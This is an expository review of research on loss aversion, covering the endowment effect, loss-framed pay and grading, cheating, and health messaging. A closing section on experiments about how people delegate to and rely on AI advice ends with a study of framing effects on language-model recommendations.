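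Xiao and colleagues measured the effect with Cohen's h, which compares two percentages. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. An h of 0.44 means that if 25% of people choose an option when it would be a change, about 46% choose it when it is the status quo.

| Decision | Effect of being the status quo (h) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Safety budget | At least 0.44 for every option | Replicated |
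| College job offers | 0.27 to 0.75 | Replicated |
| Investment portfolio | 0.16 to 0.47 | Replicated, but weaker |
| Colour of a new car | No consistent effect; 0.46 at most | Did not replicate |

Changing the colour of a car on order costs almost nothing and has a certain result, whereas changing jobs means moving house and taking a risk on new colleagues. Xiao and colleagues suggest that participants read such costs and uncertainties into the scenarios. If so, their choice to keep the status quo was often sensible. Loss aversion could also apply to the car, since a driver who switches from red to white gives up red, but strong colour preferences may have hidden the effect.

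### Inertia instead of loss

The psychologist David Gal began to doubt the usual explanation after running a mug experiment as a graduate student in 2003. According to Social Science Space's *Case Re-opened*, he found the normal price gap but noticed that most participants didn't much care about the mugs. He wondered whether they were keeping their mugs, or their money, simply because they had no strong reason to do anything else.

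Inertia can produce a gap between selling and buying prices without any extra weight on losses. Suppose a student can say only that a mug is worth between $2.25 and $5.25 to her. If she acts only when a deal is clearly good, she will sell for no less than $5.25 and pay no more than $2.25, which were the median prices at Cornell. Chapman and colleagues describe a similar formal theory, Cautious Utility, in which people who are unsure of a trade-off choose cautiously.

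The choosers' prices give this account mixed support. Choosers have to pick one thing or the other, so their price should fall somewhere in the middle of the range. At British Columbia the choosers' $3.50 was close to $3.74, the geometric mean of the buyers' $2.00 and the sellers' $7.00. At Simon Fraser the geometric mean was $4.52, but the choosers' median was $3.12, barely above the buyers', so whatever made people reluctant to trade there affected sellers much more than buyers.

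Gal separates loss aversion from inertia by removing the default. In an ordinary swap, an owner who does nothing keeps the mug. In Gal's test, owners have to choose whether to keep it or swap it, and neither happens by default. Swapping still means giving up the mug, so loss-averse owners should still favour keeping it. Owners who would have kept it only out of inertia should now pick whichever object they like better.

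A version with prices, the retention test, compares what owners would pay to keep a mug with what other people would pay to get one. Both groups have to pay if they want to end up with a mug. Loss aversion makes a clear prediction here, whether or not spending money counts as a loss:

| | Price to keep | Price to get | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending counts as a loss | G | G / λ | λ |
| Spending does not count as a loss | λ × G | G | λ |

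If λ is 2, owners should pay twice as much to keep an item as non-owners would pay to get it. Gal and Derek Rucker regard the results of such tests as evidence that an endowment effect can arise without loss aversion. But the retention test could hide loss aversion, because people don't expect to pay for something they already own, and an owner who resents the question may offer very little.

Fehr and Kübler's interviewers asked everyone whether they wanted to keep or trade what they had, and carried out any trade on the spot. Two-thirds of people still chose to keep, so the physical effort of trading, at least, does not fully explain why people keep what they have.

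### The wider case against loss aversion

Gal and Rucker, in *The Loss of Loss Aversion* (posted in 2017 and published in 2018), go well beyond mugs. They argue that losses do not, on balance, affect people more than gains do. Their argument has four steps:

1. If loss aversion is a general principle, losses should outweigh gains across most situations, not just in a few that favour it.
2. The best-known evidence comes from comparing a change with no change. It cannot distinguish a dislike of losing from a preference for leaving things alone.
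3. When researchers remove that preference, or ask people directly how much a loss or a gain would affect them, losses do not reliably come out ahead.
4. The evidence therefore does not support a general principle, and researchers should ask when losses matter more and when gains do.

Few of their critics dispute the starting point, but it sets a demanding standard. A tendency can be important without holding in most situations, and someone who claims only that λ is above 1 for sizeable sums of money does not have to show that it is also above 1 for mugs.

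The point about change and no change is the most valuable part of the argument. It applies to mug prices, swaps, insurance and any gamble that people can decline. But it shows only that these results are ambiguous. If inertia and loss aversion both predict that people will keep a mug, their keeping it is not evidence against either.

To support their claim about direct comparisons, Gal and Rucker cite the ratings of small sums in which gains had more effect than losses. They also quote Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman, who believed in loss aversion but admitted in 2001 that simple losses and gains of money did not reliably produce it. This is good evidence that loss aversion is not universal, but weaker evidence about choices, because a rating of how a loss would feel may not predict what someone will do to avoid it.

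The last step is sound if it means that nobody has established a general principle. Claiming that losses and gains have equal effects would go too far. Bleichrodt and L'Haridon, for example, obtained estimates of λ above 1 using a method that does not rely on people turning down a list of bets.

Simonson and Kivetz (2018), in *Bringing (Contingent) Loss Aversion Down to Earth*, accept that loss aversion is less universal and less firmly established than most researchers think, but they call Gal and Rucker's conclusion overstated. They find the retention test unconvincing and argue that the review underplays some of the strongest evidence, which is that people refuse bets that are highly favourable on average. But the experiments on mixed gambles showed that people refuse bets for several reasons besides loss aversion.

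E. Tory Higgins and Nira Liberman, in another reply from 2018, also agree that loss aversion is less well established than its reputation suggests, but they defend the idea of a reference point. Citing research on goals and on comparisons with other people, they argue that people are more sensitive to changes near a reference point, in either direction. Whether losses outweigh gains depends on the person and the situation. Someone focused on safety may care most about falling below the present state, while someone focused on progress may care more about improving on it. This account keeps a central idea of prospect theory but gives up a fixed λ above 1.

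### Does λ for bets predict the gap for objects?

If loss aversion causes people both to refuse bets and to set high selling prices, the same people should do both. Simon Gächter, Eric Johnson and Andreas Herrmann (2022) found that they did. They asked 660 customers of a German car manufacturer for buying and selling prices for a toy model car. In one study, 300 people gave one price each, and the average selling price was €5.79, while the average buying price was €2.89. In the other, 360 people gave both prices, and 82% asked more to sell than they would pay to buy. The median ratio of selling price to buying price was 1.73.

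Those 360 people also answered the six coin-flip questions that Mrkva and colleagues later reported. Their price ratios and their willingness to refuse bets had a rank correlation of 0.68, which is very high for such different tasks. Gächter and colleagues argue that confusion about prices could not produce this result, because nobody sets a price in a coin flip. They also doubt that inertia could produce it, because participants stated both prices before a sealed envelope revealed whether they would own the car, so they had no status quo to keep.

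That addresses the form of inertia in which people cling to an object they already have, but it doesn't rule out a habit of saying no. Someone who tends to refuse offers would refuse to sell, to buy and to take the bets, and so would look loss averse on both measures. The result has also been hard to repeat, since Zeif and Yechiam found only a weak link in their online version.

Chapman and colleagues found no positive link. They asked 4,000 American adults for buying and selling prices for lottery tickets, so that both measures concerned money. The endowment effect itself replicated well. On average, people asked for 90% of a ticket's expected value to sell it and offered 68% to buy it. The selling price was higher than the buying price for 58% of people and lower for 30%.

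But λ did not predict the size of the gap. Among the 3,000 people whose λ came from adaptive questions, the correlation between the two was −0.03, which is close to zero. With another measure of loss aversion, the correlation was clearly negative, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Random error is unlikely to explain this, because the team measured the prices twice and found them fairly consistent.

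Buying and selling prices were also almost uncorrelated (−0.11). If people differed mainly in λ, those with the highest selling prices should have had the lowest buying prices, and the correlation should have been strongly negative. Selling prices and buying prices were also related to answers to different sets of questions about risk. People seem to treat selling a lottery ticket and buying one as separate problems.

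The evidence for a positive link in subgroups is thin. Pittsburgh students and the top 5% of scorers on an intelligence test showed hints of one, and an earlier study had found one among students at Brown University. But across 150 comparisons, Chapman and colleagues found six significant positive results and 20 negative ones, at a threshold where chance alone would produce seven or eight positive ones.

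Fehr and Kübler's results count against the idea that the contrast with the car buyers arises because a toy car is an object and a lottery ticket is not. Their towels and notebooks were also objects, but the correlation between swapping and λ was only 0.01. A single decision to keep or swap is a noisy measure, because anyone who happened to receive the item they preferred would keep it whatever their λ. Almost everyone in the sample was also cautious about the hypothetical bets, which left less variation to detect. With about 2,600 people, though, a correlation anywhere near 0.68 should have been obvious.

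People may instead have separate loss aversion coefficients for money and for possessions. If so, loss aversion could still explain the results with mugs, but a λ measured with coin flips could not be used to predict how someone treats a possession. *Heterogeneity of Gain-Loss Attitudes* describes an experiment that begins by measuring loss aversion for possessions. Participants (607 people, and another 417 in a preregistered repeat) received one of two objects at random and then reported how much they wanted each.

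Fehr and Kübler did find that swapping predicted other behaviour. People who swapped were 1.7 percentage points more likely to move home within a year and about six points more likely to own shares, but no more likely to be self-employed. Fehr and Kübler suggest that moving and investing, like swapping, mean giving up something one already has. A general readiness to change things would also explain this pattern, as well as why swapping was not linked to λ.

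## Loss-framed pay, grades and messages

If people give extra weight to losing what they already have, an employer should get more work for the same money by paying a bonus in advance and taking it back for poor work, instead of paying it afterwards for good work. This is a form of loss framing, or describing an outcome as something to lose when it could equally be described as something to gain. The prediction holds only if λ is above 1 and workers come to treat the advance as their own money, so that it becomes their reference point.

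### What loss aversion predicts about effort

Suppose a worker is paid to solve up to 100 simple puzzles. Under a gain-framed contract, she starts with nothing and earns 25 cents for each puzzle she solves. Under a loss-framed contract, she receives $25 at the start and returns 25 cents for each one she doesn't solve. Both contracts pay her the same amount for the same number of solved puzzles.

If she regards the $25 as hers, each puzzle saves her from a 25-cent loss, which matters to her as much as a gain of λ × 25 cents. With a λ of 2, that is 50 cents, so the new wording should motivate her as much as doubling her pay. With a λ of 1.1, it is 27.5 cents, equivalent to a 10% raise.

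How much more she does depends on how strongly she responds to pay. Suppose the effort each puzzle takes rises in proportion to the number she has done, and she stops when the reward no longer makes up for the effort of another. If she solves 30 puzzles under the gain-framed contract, she will solve 60 under the loss-framed one with a λ of 2, but only 33 with a λ of 1.1. Few people could double their output in a short task, so the real difference would be smaller.

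### Teachers who might have to repay a bonus

The best-known positive result comes from a real version of the bonus scheme Brown and colleagues imagined. *Enhancing the Efficacy of Teacher Incentives through Framing* (Fryer, Levitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in nine schools in Chicago Heights, Illinois, between 2010 and 2012. Teachers in the loss group received $4,000 during the school year and agreed to return some or all of it if their students' results were below average. If the results were above average, they received up to $4,000 more. Teachers in the gain group received the same total for the same results, all at the end of the year. A control group was offered no bonus.

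In the first year, loss-framed bonuses raised maths scores by 0.234 standard deviations compared with the control group. Gain-framed bonuses raised them by about 0.1, which was not significant, and the difference between the two bonuses fell just short of significance (p = 0.051). In the second year, neither bonus had an effect. Over both years, the estimated effects were 0.124 for the loss group and 0.051 for the gain group. The gap of 0.073 is only slightly larger than the standard error of either estimate, so the pooled results are weak evidence that the framing mattered.

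The second-year results are hard to interpret. The teachers' union agreed to the experiment on condition that every participating teacher be offered a bonus in at least one year, so the second control group contained only newcomers and teachers who had already been offered one. Many students also moved between teachers in different groups. Fryer and colleagues suggest that these problems may partly explain why the second year showed no effect, but they accept that the first-year result may not replicate.

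Even the first-year result is an imperfect test of loss aversion. A teacher confident of above-average results had no reason to fear losing the $4,000, and earned $80 for each extra point of her students' average percentile rank under either contract. If a teacher thought results above and below average were equally likely, an extra point would be worth (80λ + 80)/2, which is $120 with a λ of 2 and $84 with a λ of 1.1. The framing therefore adds only half as much motivation as in the puzzle example. The loss group also had the use of $4,000 for several months, which may have made some teachers feel trusted or obliged to work harder.

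### Laboratory and field results

Ferraro and Tracy (2022), in *A reassessment of the potential for loss-framed incentive contracts to increase productivity*, pooled 26 experiments from 20 publications, including the teacher experiment. Each experiment compared a loss-framed contract with a gain-framed one that paid the same for the same performance. People were more productive under the loss-framed contract in 21 of the 26. The average effect was 0.16 standard deviations, enough to move a typical worker from the 50th percentile to about the 56th, but it varied greatly with the setting.

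| Experiments | Effect of loss framing (standard deviations) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 26 | 0.16 | 0.05 to 0.27 |
| Laboratory | 0.33 | 0.11 to 0.56 |
| Between laboratory and field | 0.21 | −0.01 to 0.43 |
| Field | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.07 |
| Money paid in advance | 0.24 | 0.01 to 0.46 |
| Only the wording changed | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.17 |

A simple two-group experiment needs roughly 145 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the laboratory effect of 0.33, but about 39,000 per group to detect the field effect of 0.02.

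People may respond differently in a laboratory, but Ferraro and Tracy also found signs of publication bias. Effects were largest in the smallest studies, and the laboratory studies had a median of 114 participants, compared with 236 in the field studies. If the true effect is small, a small study can reach statistical significance only by overestimating it, so publication bias distorts the published results of small studies the most.

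Two laboratory studies show how easily a disappointing result can be overlooked. One was part of a long government report, and the other had a title and abstract about cheating. Without these two studies, the laboratory average would have been 0.52.

Ferraro and Tracy also used trim-and-fill, which estimates how many studies are missing from the thin side of a funnel plot and adds them. This lowered the laboratory average from 0.33 to 0.02, the same as in the field, with a 95% interval from −0.19 to 0.23. The correction is rough because it assumes that missing studies explain the lopsided plot. The result makes the original 0.33 hard to trust but doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

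### A larger laboratory test

Ferraro and Tracy then ran their own experiment with 268 students at Georgia State University. The students counted the 1s in grids of 25 digits. Each student worked one four-minute round under each of the two contracts from the puzzle example, with the order randomized by session. They received the $25 in cash before the loss-framed round. During each round, students could take 20-second breaks that paid 30 cents each.

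Students completed an average of 30.17 grids under the loss-framed contract and 29.26 under the gain-framed one. The difference of 0.91 grids (95% interval 0.18 to 1.63) is about 3% more output, or 0.12 standard deviations. Ferraro and Tracy excluded two understaffed sessions, with 16 students in total. Including those sessions would have reduced the difference to 0.7 grids.

We can't work out λ from the 3% increase alone, because the increase also depends on how strongly students respond to pay. If they could barely work any faster, even a λ of 2 might add only 3%, but if they responded strongly to pay, a λ of 1.1 would be enough to add that much. A third contract, gain-framed at 50 cents a grid, would have helped to estimate λ, because if λ is 2, it should work about as well as the loss-framed contract at 25 cents.

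The target of 100 grids complicates the prediction further. Nobody completed more than 50, so even the fastest student had to return half the money, and the average student returned about $17.50 and kept $7.50. Because the value curve flattens, saving another 25 cents matters less to someone who is already losing $17.50. If both exponents are 0.88, the loss-framed contract multiplies the motivation to complete one more grid by:

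λ × (7.50 / 17.50)^0.12 = 0.90λ

The result is 1.81 with a λ of 2 but only 0.99 with a λ of 1.1, so a mildly loss-averse student would have no extra reason to work.

After trying both contracts, 66% of students chose the gain-framed one for a final round, 22% chose the loss-framed one and 13% were indifferent. A contract that workers dislike may make it harder for employers to recruit. Other researchers had found a preference for loss-framed contracts, but their participants had not tried both and chosen directly between them.

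The benefit also appeared only among students who preferred the loss-framed contract. They completed about 3.5 more grids under it, while the others completed 0.2 more. Ferraro and Tracy suggest that such a contract might help less productive workers commit to working harder. But the students chose after seeing how they had done, and some may have picked the contract under which they had done better by chance. That would produce the same pattern even if the framing affected everyone equally.

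### Starting with full marks

Teachers can apply loss framing to grades at almost no cost by starting students with full marks and deducting points for mistakes. *Learning to win by fearing to lose* (Ertl, Holb and Bakó, 2026) reports that this consistently improved university students' results. Ertl's doctoral thesis, *Essays in Behavioral Economics* (2025), gives the numbers from an earlier version of the study.

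The experiment was run in a first-year macroeconomics course at Corvinus University of Budapest, and the analysis covered 321 of the 461 students enrolled. One group gained points throughout the semester, and another started with 100 points and lost them. A hybrid group gained points during the semester but lost them on the final exam. After statistical adjustments, students who were losing points scored 4.9 percentage points higher on their best three semester tests and 7.9 percentage points higher on the final. The difference on the final is about 0.31 standard deviations, far above the average of 0.02 in Ferraro and Tracy's field experiments.

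The final exam is better evidence than the semester tests, because it was multiple choice, while the teachers who marked the semester tests knew which group each student was in. But the researchers assigned whole classes to the groups, not individual students, and there were only 14 classes. In the loss group, 61% of students had Tuesday classes, compared with none in the gain group. Of the 30 students who scored zero on the final and had probably dropped out, 25 were in the gain group. Leaving them out reduced the effect to about 5.2 points. Loss framing may have kept students in the course, but a few unusual classes could have produced the same imbalance.

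The hybrid group's results are another reason for caution. This group was graded the same way as the gain group during the semester, so the loss group should have outperformed both by about the same amount. Instead, its adjusted lead on the best three tests was 2.7 points over the gain group and 11.3 points over the hybrid group. Ertl suggests that the hybrid group may have had different kinds of students. The gap of almost nine points between these two identically graded groups is larger than the reported effect on the final.

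Ertl and colleagues also conclude that the benefit does not fade as students get used to losing points. In the thesis, students who had lost points all semester did about as well on the final as students losing them for the first time. But the adjusted difference between the two groups was 5.5 points, with a standard error of 4.9, so the comparison could easily have missed some fading.

Earlier classroom experiments had mixed results:

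- McEvoy (2016), in *Loss Aversion and Student Achievement*, found higher grades under loss framing in a statistics course, after adjusting for other influences on performance.
- Apostolova-Mihaylova and colleagues' *Heterogeneous Gender Effects Under Loss Aversion in the Economics Classroom* (2015) reports no average difference in final grades at the University of Kentucky, although women did worse than men under loss framing.
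- Valentin Wagner, an economist in Düsseldorf, found that German pupils answered more questions under loss framing, but that it reduced motivation among low performers.

### Cheating to avoid a loss

A stronger incentive to perform well should also be a stronger incentive to cheat. In 2016, Grolleau, Kocher and Sutan reported that people overstated the number of puzzles they had solved by much more when they stood to lose money than when they stood to gain it. Several other teams found similar effects, but others found none.

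Zeif and Yechiam (2025), in *The effect of gain and loss framing on cheating*, ran seven studies with 3,803 American online workers. They set the base payments so that a given report earned the same in both frames. In some studies, participants generated random numbers on their own computers and reported the results, which nobody could check. In others, they marked their own answers or could break the rules by looking up an answer. The table shows the results of five studies.

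| Possible sign of cheating | Gain frame | Loss frame |
|---|---|---|
| Said random numbers averaged above 0.5, for $1 | 58.7% | 63.2% |
| The same, for $0.20 | 60.4% | 64.5% |
| The same, for $5 | 62.2% | 66.3% |
| Correct answers claimed out of 6 | 4.10 | 4.05 |
| Correct answers claimed out of 15 | 6.05 | 5.98 |
| Gave the answer shown by a search engine | 16.0% | 16.5% |

People cheated a lot. On the 15-question test, those who marked their own work claimed about six correct answers, while those whose answers the researchers marked got 1.9. But framing made no significant difference in any study. The pooled effect was 0.004 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.061 to 0.069, which is good evidence against anything but a very small average effect in tasks like these. In each of the first three rows, the share of favourable reports was four to five percentage points higher under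 the loss frame, but even taken together those differences could be due to chance.

Zeif and Yechiam's experiment was not an exact replication of Grolleau and colleagues', which used larger bonuses and handed out the cash in advance. The original also assigned whole rooms to one frame, and participants' results were strongly correlated with their neighbours' (0.60). If cheating spread within rooms, a few people could have created much of the difference between frames. Zeif and Yechiam suggest that researchers' faith in loss aversion may also have made positive findings easier to publish. Gal and Rucker similarly argued that loss aversion had become a default explanation.

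Even if the loss frame had increased cheating, that would not have been clear evidence of loss aversion. Cheaters risk being caught, and people tend to take risks to avoid a loss whatever their degree of loss aversion (λ).

### Messages about gains and losses

Persuasive messages use loss framing without changing anyone's pay. A dentist can tell patients that flossing will protect their gums or that not flossing will damage their gums. If people generally give losses more weight than gains, warnings like the second should be more persuasive on any topic.

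The communication researchers Daniel O'Keefe and Jakob Jensen found no such general advantage. In 2007, they pooled 93 studies of messages about preventing disease, with 21,656 participants. Gain-framed messages were slightly more persuasive, but the correlation was only 0.03, and the difference came mainly from messages about dental hygiene. In 2009, they pooled 53 studies of messages about detecting disease, with 9,145 participants. Loss-framed messages were more persuasive in these studies, but the correlation was only about 0.04, and the difference came mainly from messages about breast cancer.

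Correlations this small explain less than 0.2% of the variation in how people respond. The change of direction also fits poorly with a simple account based on λ, which predicts that loss-framed messages will work better in both cases. But messages test loss aversion only indirectly, because the gain and loss versions often mention different consequences, and readers can easily translate one into the other.

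### When the frame does not move the reference point

A framing experiment that finds no effect does not establish that λ is 1. Suppose a share m of workers treat an advance as their own money, while the rest see it as money they have yet to earn. If value is proportional to money, the average weight on each dollar at stake, compared with a gain-framed contract, is:

1 + m(λ − 1)

If nobody treats the advance as their own, m is 0 and the weight is 1, even if everyone has a λ of 2. If a tenth of workers treat it as their own, a λ of 2 gives a weight of 1.1, the same as if all of them did and λ were 1.1. The experiment can therefore measure the combined effect of m and λ but cannot separate them.

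Many experiments probably have a low m, because participants who read that they will "lose" part of a payment they haven't received may just work out what they will be paid. In Ferraro and Tracy's experiment, students did a practice round first, so they could probably tell that they would not keep most of the $25. If their reference point was the pay they expected, it would have been about the same under both contracts. The average effect was larger when people received the money in advance (0.24) than with wording alone (0.08), which fits this explanation, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.20).

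Zeif and Yechiam acknowledge that they did not check how participants perceived the two frames and that the money at risk was a windfall. But in one study they also offered participants an even bet to win or lose the amount each had just reported, and 80% accepted. λ was therefore probably not above 1 for most people at those stakes, so framing might have had no effect even if it had moved the reference point.

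If defenders of loss aversion use the argument about reference points to explain away every null result, no framing experiment can count against them. To test the argument, researchers would have to ask participants, before they start work, how much of the money they already regard as theirs, and measure λ separately with mixed gambles for similar sums. If the argument is right, loss framing should have its largest effect on people who have a high λ and also regard the advance as their own. An equally large effect among people with a λ of 1 would need another explanation, such as the one Ferraro and Tracy mention, that workers infer from a loss-framed contract how much the employer expects them to do.

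## Designing experiments on how people respond to AI

Researchers often find that people prefer human judgment even when an algorithm performs better, a tendency called algorithm aversion. Some have tried to explain or reduce it with loss aversion. Loss aversion can enter an experiment at four points: the hypothesis that an AI's errors count for more than its successes, the description of pay as a gain or a loss, the effect size used to decide how many people to recruit, and the model fitted to the results. Assuming a λ of 2.25 can cause a different mistake at each point.

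### When delegating to an AI is worthwhile

Suppose someone can hand a task to an AI or leave it undone. She gains $10 if the AI succeeds and loses $10 if it fails, while leaving the task undone costs nothing. Let p be the AI's success rate. If she values money linearly and takes probabilities at face value, delegating is worthwhile when:

10p − 10λ(1 − p) > 0

p > λ / (1 + λ)

With a λ of 1, people would accept an AI that succeeds more than half the time. The required success rate is 69% with Tversky and Kahneman's λ of 2.25, 66% with Brown and colleagues' 1.955, 57% with Walasek, Mullett and Stewart's 1.31, and 52% with Yechiam and Zeif's 1.07. People would therefore reject an AI that succeeds 60% of the time if either of the two higher estimates is right, and accept it if either of the two lower ones is. The loss-tolerant half of Chapman and colleagues' American sample would accept some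 AIs that fail more often than they succeed.

Most experiments on AI advice offer a different choice, between the AI's answer and someone else's. Suppose she could do the task herself with a success rate of q and the same $10 at stake. She should then delegate when:

p − λ(1 − p) > q − λ(1 − q)

(1 + λ)(p − q) > 0

Because 1 + λ is always positive, she should delegate whenever p is higher than q, whatever her λ. Loss aversion therefore can't explain why people reject an AI that they know is better than they are, unless an AI's failure is worse for them than their own. Blame or embarrassment might make it worse, but the researcher would have to measure that.

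Even when the alternative is to do nothing, a person who requires a 69% success rate may have a λ of 1 rather than 2.25, if keeping control is worth $3.85 to her. *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf) found evidence of a preference for control in two laboratory experiments on hiring and forecasting. People delegated too little to both AI and human agents, even when they knew that the agents performed better, and they were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human. Three experiments by Schaap, with 841 participants, also found little algorithm aversion by default. Participants weighed control against benefits, and the balance depended on the context.

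Larger stakes can separate loss aversion from a desire for control, just as they can separate it from a fixed reluctance to bet. At $100, the threshold falls to about 52% if control is worth a fixed $3.85, but stays at 69% if λ is 2.25.

### Do errors count for more than successes?

Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues, who introduced the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015, found that people used a superior algorithm less after seeing it make mistakes. Bizer, Filiz and colleagues (2024), in *Casting out the devil with Beelzebub?*, cite evidence that people forgive an algorithm's errors less readily than a human's. This might look like loss aversion if each error is treated as a loss and each success as a gain.

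But ordinary learning can also make errors count for more than successes. Suppose a user thinks an AI is equally likely to be 95% or 75% accurate, so she expects 85% accuracy. One correct answer raises her estimate only to 86.2%, because both kinds of AI are usually right. One error lowers it to 78.3%, because the less accurate AI makes five times as many errors. The error changes her estimate more than five times as much as the correct answer does, even though she has gained and lost nothing.

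*Learning to Trust* (2026) provides evidence of this kind of learning. Participants judged AIs whose stated confidence did not always match their accuracy. When the AI was overconfident, the fitted learning rate for general trust was 0.46 after errors and 0.29 after correct answers. In another condition, it was 0.14 after errors and 0.51 after correct answers. Dividing the rate after errors by the rate after correct answers and calling the result λ would give 1.59 in the first condition and 0.27 in the second. The paper attributes the difference to people learning more from whichever outcome is more informative.

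Researchers therefore need to measure beliefs as well as choices. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes misjudging how likely the AI is to be right from making a poor choice given that judgment, though the two can look alike. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people who were more confident that the AI would be correct were much more likely to delegate to it. If a participant thinks that a 75%-accurate AI is right only 55% of the time, her refusal to use it is weak evidence of how she weighs losses.

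### Loss framing and the choice between humans and AI

Two papers tested whether the threat of a loss makes people more willing to choose an AI over a human, and they reached opposite conclusions.

In several studies in *Humans’ Use of AI Assistance*, Bockstedt and Buckman (2025) let participants delegate a task to a human or an AI assistant. When participants earned money for good performance, they strongly preferred the human, even after seeing evidence that the AI was better. When they instead started with money and lost some for poor performance, they delegated to the human and the AI at similar rates. The result held for tasks of different complexity and for different amounts of money. Bockstedt and Buckman attribute it to greater situational awareness, with people paying closer attention when they faced a loss.

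That explanation doesn't require a λ above 1. If people tend to pick a human out of habit, anything that makes them think harder about the choice could weaken the preference. Habit could therefore explain why people prefer a human under gain framing, and closer attention could explain why that preference disappears under loss framing.

Bizer and colleagues expected the same result and found the opposite. They recruited 200 students in Germany, who completed 50 rounds of a tedious coding task. Half then received €5 in cash and could lose €3 of it on an investment. The others earned €2 and could gain €3. Everyone had to choose either an algorithm or a human expert to manage the investment. The algorithm had a 70% chance of the better outcome and the expert had a 60% chance. Participants in both groups ended with either €2 or €5, and each option had the same average payoff in both groups.

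When people could gain money, 9% chose the expert, compared with 23% when they could lose it. The 14-percentage-point difference is statistically significant, but with 100 people per group, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 4 to 24 points.

Loss aversion predicts the opposite. The algorithm's advantage is worth an average of 30 cents in gains, or 30 cents × λ in avoided losses. Someone who sometimes chooses carelessly should make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In the logistic model that researchers use to estimate λ, if 91% choose the algorithm under the gain frame, a λ of 2 implies that about 99% will choose it under the loss frame, but 77% did.

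Inertia cannot easily explain the result either, because both options required an active choice. Bizer and colleagues suggest that a loss makes the decision feel more serious and that people trust algorithms less when the consequences are severe. *When it really matters*, a laboratory experiment by some of the same researchers, found that people were less willing to use a superior algorithm for important decisions. People may also default to a human expert when they are worried. The wording may have affected the result too, since one group read about chances of losing and the other about chances of winning.

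Baseline algorithm aversion also differed greatly between the two papers. Bizer and colleagues' students knew the exact odds, and nearly all of them chose the algorithm under the gain frame, so loss framing had little aversion to remove. That could explain why loss framing did not reduce aversion, but not why it increased it. Bizer and colleagues also describe a 2023 experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which gains and losses had different effects on trust in human recommendations but not on trust in a computer's. Researchers have therefore found that losses can increase people's willingness to rely on a machine, reduce it or leave it unchanged, and a single value of λ cannot predict all three results.

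### Penalties for wrong answers

*Raising the Stakes* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) studied whether a threatened bonus helps people use AI advice well. Online workers judged whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine or fake, saw an AI's prediction and then gave a final answer. Some received a flat payment. Others could lose part of a bonus with each mistake, 80 cents from a possible $2 on the high-stakes reviews and 10 cents from a possible $1 on the low-stakes ones.

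In the first experiment, with 85 people, those facing high stakes more often switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they had been wrong. Those facing low stakes were worse than the flat-pay group at rejecting bad advice. Overall accuracy was 48% to 49% whether or not people had a bonus to lose, about the same as guessing. In a second experiment, with 76 people, the AI also explained its predictions, and the high-stakes advantage was no longer significant.

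The evidence for the high-stakes effect is weak. The paper reports a p-value of 0.008 but a rank-biserial effect size of only 0.023, on a scale where zero means no difference. In a sample of 85, an effect that small should have a p-value of about 0.85, so at least one of the figures is probably wrong. The bonus was also very easy to lose, because three mistakes forfeited it and a typical participant would make about four on the eight high-stakes reviews.

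The larger problem is that nobody received a gain-framed bonus. Unlike the flat payment, the threatened bonus depended on performance and was described as something to lose. Performance pay alone can change how much people rely on AI. In a price estimation task with almost 1,500 participants, Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues (2024) found that people relied more on an algorithm when their pay depended on performance than when it was fixed (*Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*). *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports that changing which behaviour earned a reward reduced excessive reliance on AI among 180 participants. To isolate loss framing, researchers need a gain-framed group that earns the same for the same answers.

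Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky (2026), in *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, registered a plan for an experiment that varies the penalty for wrong answers. They aimed to recruit 400 people to count objects in images, with an AI whose recommendations are right two-thirds of the time. Each correct answer earns 25 cents, and each wrong answer costs 12.5, 25 or 37.5 cents, depending on the group.

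If participants can leave a task blank at no cost and have no idea of the answer themselves, following the AI is worthwhile when:

λ < 2 × reward / penalty

The limits are 4, 2 and 1.33 for the three penalties. Someone with a λ of 2.25 should follow the AI at the smallest penalty but leave the task blank at the other two. Someone with a λ of 1.31 should follow it at all three, though only barely at the largest. The experiment could distinguish the traditional estimate from a lower one, provided that people judge each task separately. If they consider all 30 tasks in a round together, λ hardly matters. At the middle penalty, for example, following the AI every time would produce about 20 right answers and ten wrong ones, for a profit of $2.50.

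Chupak and colleagues also predict that people will pay more for access to the AI when penalties are higher. This result would not be evidence of loss aversion, because higher penalties make accuracy more valuable to anyone. For someone with a λ of 1 whose accuracy improves by ten percentage points with the AI, access is worth 3.75 cents per task at the smallest penalty and 6.25 cents at the largest. The plan sensibly includes paid questions about the AI's accuracy, which will help separate beliefs from preferences.

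### "20% wrong" and "80% correct"

Some experiments change only the description of the AI. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked 175 students to imagine they were clinicians classifying tissue samples. Before starting, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third received no information about accuracy. The AI was always wrong about one type of sample, in which 40% of the cells were dark and 60% were light.

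With the AI's help, students misclassified those samples 13% of the time after the "20% wrong" message, 20% of the time after the "80% correct" message and 29% of the time with no message. The difference between the two messages was not significant, although Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasizing errors protects people more than emphasizing accuracy. The clearest difference was between the "20% wrong" group and the group with no message, and it appeared only in the second half of the AI-assisted trials.

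The difference between 13% and 20% is about 0.23 standard deviations. Reliably detecting an effect of that size would take about 310 people per group, but these groups had 64 and 52. The experiment therefore provides little evidence for or against an effect of wording. Vicente and Matute also cite research by Kim and Song, who found that information about accuracy reduced trust in an AI, but that it didn't matter whether the information was positive or negative. *Differences in Investment Behavior* likewise found no overall effect of positive or negative messages on trust in human and automated financial advisers.

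An effect of wording would still not measure λ, because the students had no money at stake and a warning about errors may simply draw attention to errors. Inertia is a plausible alternative explanation, since the AI's label appeared beside each sample and accepting it took less thought than checking the cells.

Wording can also change what the AI recommends. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) tested seven language models on high-stakes questions with the same probabilities described as gains or losses. The recommendation changed category in 32% of 6,644 cases, and the models rated the risk higher under the loss wording. If a live model answers both versions of a question, the two groups of participants may therefore receive different advice. To measure how people respond to the wording, the experiment has to give both groups the same advice.

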